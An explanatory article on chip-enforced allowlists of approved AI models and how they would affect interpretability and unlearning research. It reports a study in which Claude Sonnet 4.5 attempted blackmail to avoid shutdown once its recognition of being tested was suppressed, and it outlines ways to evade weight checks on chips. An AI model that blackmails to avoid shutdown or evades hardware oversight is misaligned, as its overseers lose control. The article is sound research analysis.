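# Costs of chip-enforced model allowlists to interpretability and academic AI research

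## What is a chip-enforced model allowlist?

A chip-enforced model allowlist is a proposed way to control artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. An authority, such as a national regulator or an international body, would keep a list of approved AI models, and the specialised chips in data centres would run only those models. The proposal is a form of compute governance, the part of AI policy that works through computing power. Its purpose is to stop dangerous models from running, including previously harmless models that someone has altered to do damage. Scientists also alter models to find out how they work, and they seldom know in advance which alterations they will need, so an allowlist could obstruct research as well as misuse.

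### Weights, activations and accelerators

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers in those multiplications are called weights. For example, a network with four weights might multiply its input by 3 and by 1 to get two intermediate values, multiply the first by 4 and the second by 2, and add the results. For an input of 5, the intermediate values are 15 and 5 and the output is 70. For an input of 2, they are 6 and 2 and the output is 28. These intermediate values, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay the same. A large language model works on the same principle, with billions of weights and a small extra operation between the steps.

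Training sets a model's weights. It usually starts from random numbers and adjusts them using a very large body of data. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and it produces derived weights that differ from the originals. Inference means running a model with its weights fixed, for example to answer a question. All three run mainly on AI accelerators, chips such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly.

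### Why control the chip?

Rules about computing power have so far focused on the size of training runs. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Such limits do not cover a person who starts from a finished model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Someone who downloads a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore usually adapt it with less than 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

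Running a model also takes fewer chips than training one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), large-scale training links thousands of chips, whereas dozens to a few hundred are enough for efficient inference. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Once a developer has published a model's weights (making it an open-weight model), it cannot recall them, and the filters and monitoring on its own servers do not affect copies on other people's machines.

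Those copies still need accelerators, and only a few firms can make advanced ones. This makes the chip an attractive place for a check, which would apply each time somebody loads a model, however little computation they plan to use. Cloud companies could do some of this without special hardware, since they can already suspend customers or decline to deploy unlicensed models. But as Ansari points out, such measures don't cover machines that an organisation keeps on its own premises.

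### How a check would work

The sequence below is hypothetical. It joins together components that exist in some form or that engineers have described.

The authority first needs a compact way to identify an approved model. It would use a hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. For example, a toy procedure could write the four weights of the small network in a row, as 3142, and divide by 97. The remainder, 38, is the fingerprint. If the second weight changes from 1 to 2, the row becomes 3242 and the fingerprint becomes 41, although the new network behaves much like the old one (for an input of 5, it gives 80 instead of 70).

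The toy version is easy to cheat, because the weights 3, 2, 3 and 9 also give 38. Real hash functions make such matches practically impossible to find. SHA-256, a common standard, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and similar inputs give results that look unrelated. For example, the hash of "1" begins 6b86b273 and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. But this also means that a hash can't be used to tell harmless changes from harmful ones. If an engineer rounds a model's weights to save memory, the hash changes as completely as if somebody had trained the model to write malicious software. The authority would therefore have to approve every format of every model separately.

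This sensitivity is also why the list has to contain permitted models rather than forbidden ones. Anyone could get around a list of forbidden hashes by changing one weight in a forbidden model, which would give it a hash that isn't on the list.

Next, the authority signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the digital signature is genuine, and each chip would hold that public key. When a user loads a model, the chip would hash the weights, compare the result with the signed hash, and run the model only if the two match. A large model's weights are split across many chips, so the system would need a signed hash for each share or a way for the chips to combine their results.

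Chips already do something similar with their own low-level software, the firmware. With secure boot, a device starts only with firmware signed by the manufacturer. Some devices add rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. An allowlist would need both, because otherwise a user could replace the firmware that enforces it.

The last component is remote attestation, in which the chip sends a distant party a signed report of its state. The signing key is stored in the hardware, where the owner cannot easily copy it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a commercial scheme in which keys from the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, and another key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm what ran.

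Attestation makes it difficult to lie about how a chip was used, but it does not prevent the use. Petrie and Aarne state that a developer can always run other software and not produce a report. A chip-enforced allowlist therefore needs a mechanism that can block the chip, while a rule backed by inspections and penalties might work with reports alone.

### Three different rules

"Only approved models" can mean several things, and the choice matters a great deal to researchers.

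A weight check compares the stored weights with the approved version but does not check the program that uses them. A weight-and-code check also requires the program to be approved. Under an approved-training rule, a chip may train only models that the authority has approved, but it may run inference on any model. The outcomes below apply these definitions to the four-weight network, with 3, 1, 4 and 2 as the approved weights.

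| What the user does | Weight check | Weight-and-code check | Approved-training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the approved weights with the approved program | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Runs the approved weights with a new program that sets one activation to zero | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| Changes one weight by hand, saves the model and runs it | Refused | Refused | Runs |
| Fine-tunes the approved model | Starts, but the result will not load again | Refused unless the authority has approved the training program | Allowed |
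| Trains a new network from random weights | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The entry for fine-tuning under a weight check assumes that the chip checks the weights only when they are loaded. A chip that kept checking them would stop the run as soon as they changed. The approved-training rule doesn't specify whether a fine-tuned model is covered by the original model's approval or needs its own before anyone trains it further.

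A weight check permits any experiment on an approved model that leaves the stored weights unchanged, but it is easy to evade because a chip handles weights like any other numbers. A program could load the approved weights, pass the check, and then overwrite them in memory, or it could load different weights disguised as input data. An authority worried about determined evasion would therefore have good reason to choose the weight-and-code check, which controls the program too and so also refuses the new program in the second row of the table.

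### What has been proposed

No proposal described here is a complete plan for a worldwide list of approved weights. Several contain pieces of one.

Scher and Thiergart come closest, in three entries of a long list of ways states could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Under "workload approval", a verifier examines each computing job beforehand, and chips work only when they receive a valid signature for it. Scher and Thiergart note that the verifier may need extensive access to the developer's algorithms to do this. Under "software and firmware restrictions", chips perform only approved functions, such as training only on models that an international authority has approved, which is the approved-training rule. The third entry, "allow list operation stack", amounts to a weight-and-code check. An authority would certify a task as specific as running the 70-billion-weight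 version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on a particular type of server. It would then issue the code for that task, and chips would run no other code.

The paper also considers the reverse, a list of forbidden operations. It rates this as much less feasible and perhaps impossible, because the calculations used in training may be too similar to those in other work for a chip to distinguish them reliably. This is a serious argument for an allowlist, but an allowlist also forbids new work by default, because that work is not yet on the list.

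A second line of work concerns flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each accelerator in a tamper-proof casing with a small "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, monitor the data and instructions that pass through, and either certify facts about them or block operations that break a set of rules. If someone forced the casing open, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner, one government, or a group of states could write the rules.

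An allowlist is one possible set of rules for such a device, and the paper describes something close to it called "irrevocably allowed workloads". Authorities would sign particular jobs as safe, such as inference on a specific model with specific safeguards, and chips would always run these jobs, even after their operating licence had lapsed. This is meant to guarantee owners a minimum use of their chips that no regulator could withdraw. According to the paper, if authorities signed most popular models, most inference chips could run permanently without a licence, and users would apply for one only if they wanted general-purpose computing for development. Ordinary customers would then hardly notice the restriction, but researchers who edit models would need a licence from the first day.

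A simpler design would use certificates, as browsers do to recognise secure websites. A GPU would load a model only if the model came with a valid certificate from a recognised body. There is no agreed test for whether a model is safe, but the certificate could instead confirm that the model is the unmodified version its developer released, perhaps only for models above some level of capability. This is the simplest kind of weight check, and it treats every modification as suspect. Putting the check in the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, would make it quick to introduce. However, Petrie and Aarne caution that users can easily modify or replace software, unlike firmware under secure boot.

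*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft treaty from MIRI, would restrict AI training, research and chips. It does not itself set up a list of approved weights, although an allowlist could be one tool for enforcing it. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, supervise training from 10²² FLOP up to that limit, and prohibit some research on AI algorithms. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use, first by distinguishing inference on existing models from the training of new ones. The treaty would preserve access to current AI applications. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

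Lists of approved weights are also marginal in the wider debate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into broad categories. Under authorisation, it lists licences checked by a chip's firmware, official approval before training, identity checks on customers of computing providers, and licences for developers or users. An allowlist of weights is not among the paper's categories, though merging similar measures may have hidden one within a broader category.

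### How mature is the hardware?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of all three relevant entries as "medium" and estimate that each would take two to five years to design and implement. "Medium" means that the technology needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

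In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". They include the parts a weight allowlist would need, but not the allowlist itself. He rated attestation that builds on existing commercial products as near-term. He put attestation that could withstand a hostile state, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences under "requires R&D", which he defined as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

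Some of the features that an allowlist would build on are already on the market. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has secure boot and keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, and it can produce attestation reports. Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers' data, and they do not protect the GPU against its own owner. For example, an attacker with physical access can disturb the voltage at the moment a chip checks a signature, and on a chip without countermeasures the check may wrongly succeed. Petrie and colleagues reported in April 2025 that the protected mode on GPUs did not yet cover jobs that run across several of them, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. This limitation matters because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. Ansari repeats it a year later, citing Petrie and colleagues, so it may be out of date.

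The casing is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest American security rating for cryptographic hardware (level 4 of the FIPS 140 standard). These products protect cryptographic keys, whereas an accelerator has a different shape and gives off far more heat, which the casing would have to let out without giving an intruder a way in. Petrie and Aarne also mention an existing FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power consumption, a much simpler task than recognising a model's weights.

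Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once the design is finished, manufacturers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into their leading chips, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. Firmware updates would be faster because they could reach chips already in use, but they would provide weaker protection.

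How much protection an allowlist needs depends on whom it is meant to bind. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups, and states, and judges that signed firmware and secure boot can in principle deal with commercial firms. Petrie and Aarne similarly think that software backed by hardware attestation may be adequate for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat the checks would be hard to hide. A university laboratory is even easier to bind, because it has little reason to attack its own chips and much to lose if it does. A domestic allowlist on fairly ordinary hardware could therefore constrain academic researchers some years before anyone could rely on the same technology against a hostile government.

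## Which interpretability experiments would such a chip refuse?

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying what happens between its input and its output. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), researchers do most of this work by inserting their own code between the steps of the network's computation. That code may record or change activations, alter weights, or use and train a second network. It may also collect gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if an internal value changed slightly.

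An allowlist would treat these activities differently. The verdicts below assume that the model being studied is on the list and that the approved program is ordinary software that takes in text and returns text.

### Reading activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model holds a row of numbers, or activations, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. In a model of moderate size, the row might have 4,096 numbers.

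A probe is a formula that estimates from these numbers whether the model represents some fact, such as that a text is in Spanish. The researcher runs the model on many Spanish and non-Spanish texts, records the activations, and then fits the 4,096 multipliers and one constant that best separate the two groups. An ordinary processor can do the fitting, so the researcher needs the accelerator only for the recording.

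Saving a model's activations doesn't change the model, so a weight check would permit it. A weight-and-code check would refuse it, because a program that saves activations is not the approved program. The authority could fix this by approving a second version of the program that also exports activations. This would be fairly easy to concede, since the model would give the same answers as before.

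A well-known weakness of probes is that they can find information in the activations that plays no part in the model's answer. To learn what the answer depends on, researchers have to change something and see whether the output changes.

### Changing activations during a run

The simplest change is ablation, which removes one part of the network. In the four-weight network from the previous section, an input of 5 gives the activations 15 and 5, so the output is 4 × 15 + 2 × 5 = 70. If a program sets the first activation to zero, the output becomes 4 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10. The researcher could instead replace the weight 4 with 0 without changing the program, which gives 0 × 15 + 2 × 5 = 10. The two methods give the same output for every input because both remove the same term from the sum.

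The same holds for attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose that a layer has H heads and that head number h produces a vector z_h. The layer joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If W_h is the slice of the matrix that multiplies z_h, then

output = W_1 z_1 + W_2 z_2 + … + W_H z_H

Setting either the vector z_k or the slice W_k to zero deletes the term W_k z_k. For example, suppose one head produces the number 2, another produces 5, and the corresponding columns of the output matrix are (3, 1) and (4, 2). The output is 2 × (3, 1) + 5 × (4, 2) = (26, 12). Removing the second head by either method leaves (6, 2). The two methods match exactly only if the researcher zeroes z_k at every token, because an edited matrix acts on all of them.

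Researchers often replace a head's output with its average instead of zero, since the head may never output zero. If the average is a_k, the sum keeps a constant term, W_k a_k. Researchers can also make this change permanent by zeroing the slice and adding W_k a_k to the layer's bias, a stored vector that the layer adds to its result for every input.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual procedure: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at particular layers while the model generates text. One way to compute it is to run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one set of activations from the other. Many of the steps in a layer turn activations h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a bias. With a steering vector v at strength m, the result is

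Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

The bracket on the right is simply a new bias, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. In the four-weight network, adding 10 to the first activation raises the output by 40 for any input, from 70 to 110 or from 28 to 68. A stored bias of 10 would do the same. (If a model has no bias at that point, the permanent version has to add one.)

Adding a vector matches adding a new bias only if the vector is added at every token. *Steering Awareness* (2025) added it only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. A new bias would have affected every other token too.

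Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher might ask a model for the capital of France and then for the capital of Italy, copy an activation from the Italy run into the France run, and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, the copied activation probably helps determine which country the answer is about.

Patching generally has no permanent equivalent, as the four-weight network shows. An input of 2 gives a first activation of 6. If a researcher copies this 6 into a run on the input 5, the output is 4 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 34. An input of 1 gives a first activation of 3, and copying that into the run on 5 gives 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 22. With fixed weights, this network can produce only one output for the input 5, so no single edit can reproduce both results. An edit can reproduce patching if the researcher always copies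 from the same run and overwrites the activation everywhere, because the copied value is then a constant that a bias can supply.

Ablation, steering and patching would all pass a weight check and fail a weight-and-code check.

### Writing the change into the weights

Suppose a researcher has silenced an attention head and wants to save the edited model, perhaps to test it in standard software or send it to a skeptical colleague. The researcher zeroes the head's slice of the output matrix and saves the model. This changes the file's hash, so the chip refuses to load it under either check. Under a weight check, the chip would still run a program that makes the approved model behave exactly like the edited one.

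Some edits fail the check even though they do not change the model's behaviour. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a routine preparation for one reading method, in which the researcher merges part of the model's last normalisation step into the matrix that follows it. If the normalisation multiplies a value by 2 and the next weight is 3, a single weight of 6 can replace both. The merged model gives the same outputs, but a researcher who saved it could not load it again.

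Researchers also treat steering as separate from methods that train or edit weights, as the survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) does. This distinction helps describe how a method works, but it is a poor guide to what the method does to a model.

Xu and colleagues directly compared the effects of three kinds of change to one layer of two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B: an ordinary update to the layer's weights, a compressed update known as LoRA, and a steering vector. They varied the strength of each change and measured "preference" and "utility". Preference is the probability of an answer that shows a target trait relative to the probability of its opposite, such as a glowing restaurant review relative to a damning one. Utility is how likely the model was to give a valid answer of either kind.

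The curves had much the same shape for full weight updates, LoRA updates and steering vectors. Preference at first changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the change and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew. The shapes were similar even though the changes differ greatly in size. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 8 has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096. The result does not support the idea that changes to stored weights are a distinct and more serious kind of change. However, it comes from only two models of moderate size and may not hold for others, and similar curves do not make the methods interchangeable.

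A weight check would let Xu and colleagues run the steering part of this comparison but not save and reload a model with updated weights. A weight-and-code check would block the whole comparison.

Interventions during a run can also weaken a model's safety training. A weight check does little to prevent that, but it does stop a scientist who openly saves an edited model and asks others to examine it. If the authority also controls the program, it blocks both temporary and permanent versions of the change, as well as probes.

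Approving research software without giving up control is difficult. NNsight, free software built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, stores each experiment as a separate description of which values to read and which to overwrite, which also lets a remote service run the experiment on its own machines. In one example, a few lines of code set three values in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, and the model produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

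If the authority approved NNsight once, all later experiments would reach the chip as data and pass the check. Harmful changes would also pass, because NNsight supports weight updates and training. The authority could instead approve a reduced version that only reads activations or sets them to zero. This would allow some of the research, but the authority would decide in advance which kinds of experiment scientists could do.

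### Instruments with weights of their own

Single activations seldom have a clear meaning, because a model usually spreads a concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary of "features", which are often easier to interpret. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard formulas. For activations x,

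f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line turns the activations into a list of features f, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second line uses the remaining features to build x̂, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping the number of active features small.

An autoencoder with 4,096 activations and 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion weights. The matrices W_enc and W_dec each have 4,096 × 131,072 = 536,870,912 weights, and the two biases add another 135,168. This autoencoder covers only one place in one layer.

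Here, a researcher who only wants to examine a model needs new weights to do it. The model under study stays as the authority approved it, but the autoencoder can't be on the allowlist beforehand because its weights don't exist until the researcher trains it. A working weight check would therefore block it, and the approved-training rule would prevent the researcher from training it.

Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, shows the scale of such work. It is an open collection of tools for studying Gemma 3, a family of five open-weight models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues trained twelve autoencoders per layer, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes (about 16,000 and 256,000 features) and two targets for the number of active features (10 and 100). They also trained versions for the chat-tuned form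 of each model, bringing the total to several thousand autoencoders.

The collection also contains transcoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one block of a layer from the block's input, so it imitates a step of the computation, while an autoencoder reproduces the activations at a single point. Researchers can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. For the two smallest models, McDougall and colleagues also trained transcoders that span all the layers.

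Google has published these instruments, so an authority could add them to the list. It would have to process thousands of files for one family of models, although software could do much of that. Listing the instruments would help researchers who use them as they are, but not those who want to improve them or build new ones for another model.

McDougall and colleagues test an autoencoder by replacing the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, mid-run and measuring how much worse the model then predicts the next token. A weight check would permit this once both networks were on the list, but a weight-and-code check would also require approval of the program that joins them. For some autoencoders, McDougall and colleagues added a short round of training in which gradients pass back through the Gemma model. This changes the autoencoder's weights but not Gemma's, so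 the new version of the autoencoder would need its own approval.

It is hard to say how much science would lose if autoencoders became unavailable. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality. Google DeepMind's team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given basic research on such tools a lower priority. But Google DeepMind (2025) expects researchers to use the Gemma Scope 2 collection to investigate unexpected behaviour in models and to audit AI agents.

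The table summarises how each check would treat the experiments described so far.

| Experiment | Fixed weight edit with the same effect | Weight check | Weight-and-code check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record activations and fit a probe | None needed | Runs | Refused, unless the approved program exports activations |
| Zero an attention head at every token | Zero its slice of the output matrix | Runs | Refused |
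| Replace a head's output with its average at every token | Zero the slice and change the bias | Runs | Refused |
| Add a steering vector at every token | Change the bias | Runs | Refused |
| Add a steering vector at one token | None in general | Runs | Refused |
| Patch activations from another run | None in general | Runs | Refused |
| Save an edited model and load it again | It is the edit | Refused | Refused |
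| Train a new autoencoder or transcoder | Does not apply | Refused | Refused |
| Use a published autoencoder | Does not apply | Refused until the file is on the list | Refused until the file and the program are approved |

### How one large study would fare

Real studies combine these techniques. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for a small set of internal representations that correspond to words a model could output, and tested whether the model relies on them when it reasons without writing down the steps. They ran most of the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main ones on other Claude models.

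The Jacobian lens ranks the words that a layer's activations incline a model to say. For each layer, researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would shift the model's final activations at that token and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. The average is a square matrix. To get the ranking, they multiply the layer's activations by this matrix and apply the model's own last step. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

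Whether a weight check would permit the lens depends on which files of numbers count as a model. An authority would need a rule for this, and a strict one would block the lens. The calculation works backwards through the network, as training does, but it does not change any weights. It does produce new matrices, which the lens uses much as a network uses its weights. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, each matrix would have about 16.8 million numbers, far fewer than an autoencoder and far more than a steering vector. Programs multiply or add the numbers in all three in much the same way. A weight-and-code check would refuse the lens program whichever rule the authority chose.

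Gurnee and colleagues then measured how strongly the model's activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", swapped the two values, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. They repeated this with 50 questions that have a similar hidden step. The swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

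For one pair of words, the swap is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which a researcher could store in the model as an extra step. But different questions need different pairs, so making the swaps permanent would require a separate modified model for each pair. If the swaps are temporary, the experiment needs only one approved model, and a weight check would allow it.

Other parts of the study can't be replaced by a permanent edit to the weights. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions from the activations at each token. The ten differ from token to token, so no fixed edit can do this in general. With the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging the sentiment of a text barely changed. This is evidence that the representations matter for some kinds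 of task and not for others.

The researchers also silenced the attention heads that seemed to specialise in passing these representations from one token to another, about 1% of the heads in the middle layers. The model's success rate at naming a concept they had added to its activations fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while silencing the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of tokens, compared with 2% for the random heads. Because they silenced the heads at every token, zeroing the matching slices of the output matrices would have had the same effect. A weight check would permit silencing the heads while the model runs, but would refuse a saved copy of the model with those slices zeroed.

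In one of the experiments, a safety audit, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never tried in 180 runs. When they suppressed the representations linked to recognising the scenario as a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The original good behaviour therefore depended partly on the model treating the scenario as artificial. An auditor who could only read the model's answers would have missed this, and a weight-and-code check would let auditors do little more than read answers.

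The study also used models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, which raises the separate problem of creating new weights.

Another experiment shows how much a read-only exemption would leave out. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model four kinds of task based on short passages. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations. When asked for the language of the passage, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence they had inserted. The pattern held across eight passages. With a program that only exports activations, they would have seen the same word in every task and could not have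 discovered that only some of the answers depended on it.

Outside researchers can repeat such work only on models whose weights they have. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the lens to nine open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. In all nine, the word the model finally produces becomes readable mainly within a particular band of layers, although the layers are less clearly separated in one Gemma model. A weight check would allow this follow-up if all nine models were on the list and the authority did not count the lens matrices as models. Under a weight-and-code check, the researchers would have needed approval for the lens program before they could test whether the result held outside Anthropic's models.

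## What would happen to studies that create new weights?

Probing, steering and patching can leave a model's stored weights alone, so a weight check could permit them. Training changes the weights at the first step. The four-weight network from the first section has the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2, and for an input of 5 it outputs 70. Suppose a researcher wants it to output 60. The training program first calculates how much the output would rise if each weight in turn rose by 1, which gives 20, 10, 15 and 5. It then lowers each weight by that number times the error, 10, times a step size of 0.001. The weights fall by 0.2, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05, to 2.8, 0.9, 3.85 and 1.95, and the output falls to 62.675.

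After this single update, the network has a new hash. The authority could not have signed that hash in advance, because it would have had to do the training itself to know the new weights. Any list of finished models has this problem, no matter how quickly the authority adds to it.

If the chip checks weights only when a file is loaded, a researcher could still train a model and test it in one uninterrupted run. This works for short experiments, but long runs crash, and engineers restart them from the last saved version. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open model with 32 billion weights at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The main part of the training took about 47 days, including restarts after crashes. Each restart loads a partly trained model, which the chip would refuse.

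Researchers could get around the allowlist by changing the weights in memory after the check. Many train only a LoRA update and store it in a separate file called an adapter, which a program could add to the approved model after loading it. But an authority that wanted to prevent misuse would have to count adapters as models too.

Researchers already use hashes to record exactly which model they ran. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives a hash for every open model in its experiments and treats each stage of training as a separate model. The smallest version of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same laboratory as Olmo 3, appears five times, from the base model to the chat model. An allowlist may therefore need five entries for what the public thinks of as one model, even before anyone modifies it.

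### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. A developer might use it to remove somebody's private details, a copyrighted book or facts that would help make a weapon. Training a new model without the unwanted data is the cleanest solution, but it is usually too expensive. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods instead fine-tune the existing model on the data to be unlearned (the forget set).

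The simplest such method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with the sign reversed. In the four-weight network, the program would add 0.2, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05 to the weights instead of subtracting them. The output would rise to 77.675, further from the 60 that the network is supposed to forget. Applied alone, this soon damages everything else the model knows, so many methods also train normally on a second body of data (the retain set). If w stands for the weights, η for the step size, L for the error on each set and λ for the importance of the retain set, one update is

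w_new = w + η∇L_forget − ηλ∇L_retain

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error changes with each weight. Other methods also produce derived weights, whether they change the formula for the error, update only some layers, or train the model to give a harmless alternative answer.

Results also depend heavily on each method's settings, such as η, λ and the number of updates. Most benchmarks for unlearning in models that handle both images and text run every method with the same settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that one such shared protocol could support contradictory conclusions about which method was better, and that many untuned methods forgot useful knowledge along with the unwanted. It concludes that a fair comparison needs a separate search for good settings for each method. It also notes that shared settings are common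 in text-only unlearning, which is easier, so the result may not apply as strongly there.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a large text-only study, shows how many models this kind of work takes. Dorna and colleagues built a common software framework for nine unlearning methods and released more than 450 sets of weights. For one comparison, they gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials, or 216 in all. The models had been trained on facts about fictitious authors, and the methods were meant to remove some of those facts. Dorna and colleagues scored each method on forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, then combined the scores with an average that falls sharply if any one of them is low.

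The method SimNPO ranked first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU with 0.52. A model never trained on the forget set scored 0.58. Gradient difference, which works roughly like the formula above, scored 0.97 on forgetting but only 0.003 on privacy, because it removed the knowledge so aggressively that the resulting model no longer behaved like a model that never had it. Dorna and colleagues caution that other ways of ranking the methods give very different orders, so an authority could not settle the question just by approving the top-ranked method.

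Dorna and colleagues instead used most of the 450 models to test whether the usual measures of forgetting can be trusted. They trained 30 models that had the target knowledge and 30 that lacked it, and checked whether each of twelve measures could tell the two groups apart. They then tried to restore the knowledge in about 400 unlearned models.

This last step, relearning, requires further training. A model that fails to answer a question may have lost the fact or may only have learned not to produce it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher briefly trains the unlearned model on the forget set and gives the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves faster, it probably still held some of the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues divide the gain of the model that never had the knowledge by the gain of the unlearned model and cap the result at 1. For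 example, if the former improves from 0.2 to 0.4 and the latter from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. In their tests, the twelve measures scored between 0.40 and 0.98, and the one they judged most reliable overall scored 0.68. Several of the measures had therefore indicated successful forgetting in models that relearned the facts faster than a model that never knew them.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same weakness in three established methods. Models treated with them quickly regained the lost knowledge when fine-tuned. The paper's new method resisted fine-tuning for longer, though not as long as a model retrained without the data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows how the number of such tests can grow. To compare two methods at points where the models had forgotten equal amounts, the researchers saved the model after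 every pass through the data and tried to restore the knowledge in each saved version.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes two tests that need no training. One draws many random answers instead of only the most likely one, and the other repeats the important words of a question. The allowlist would still restrict both tests, because the unlearned model is itself a new set of weights. A researcher could run them only in the session that created the model, and nobody else could repeat them.

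An allowlist would obstruct some research on other defences against the same threat. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that never learns about dangerous biology is harder to misuse than one that learns about it and then unlearns it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Each model took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a three-hundredth of the EU threshold.

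On one test of biological knowledge related to weapons, the unfiltered model got 36.3% of the questions right and the strictly filtered model got 24.4%, about what guessing would give. Their average scores on general knowledge were nearly the same, at 56.1% and 55.5%. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing biology back by fine-tuning each model four times, for up to 10,000 steps, on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. One fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs.

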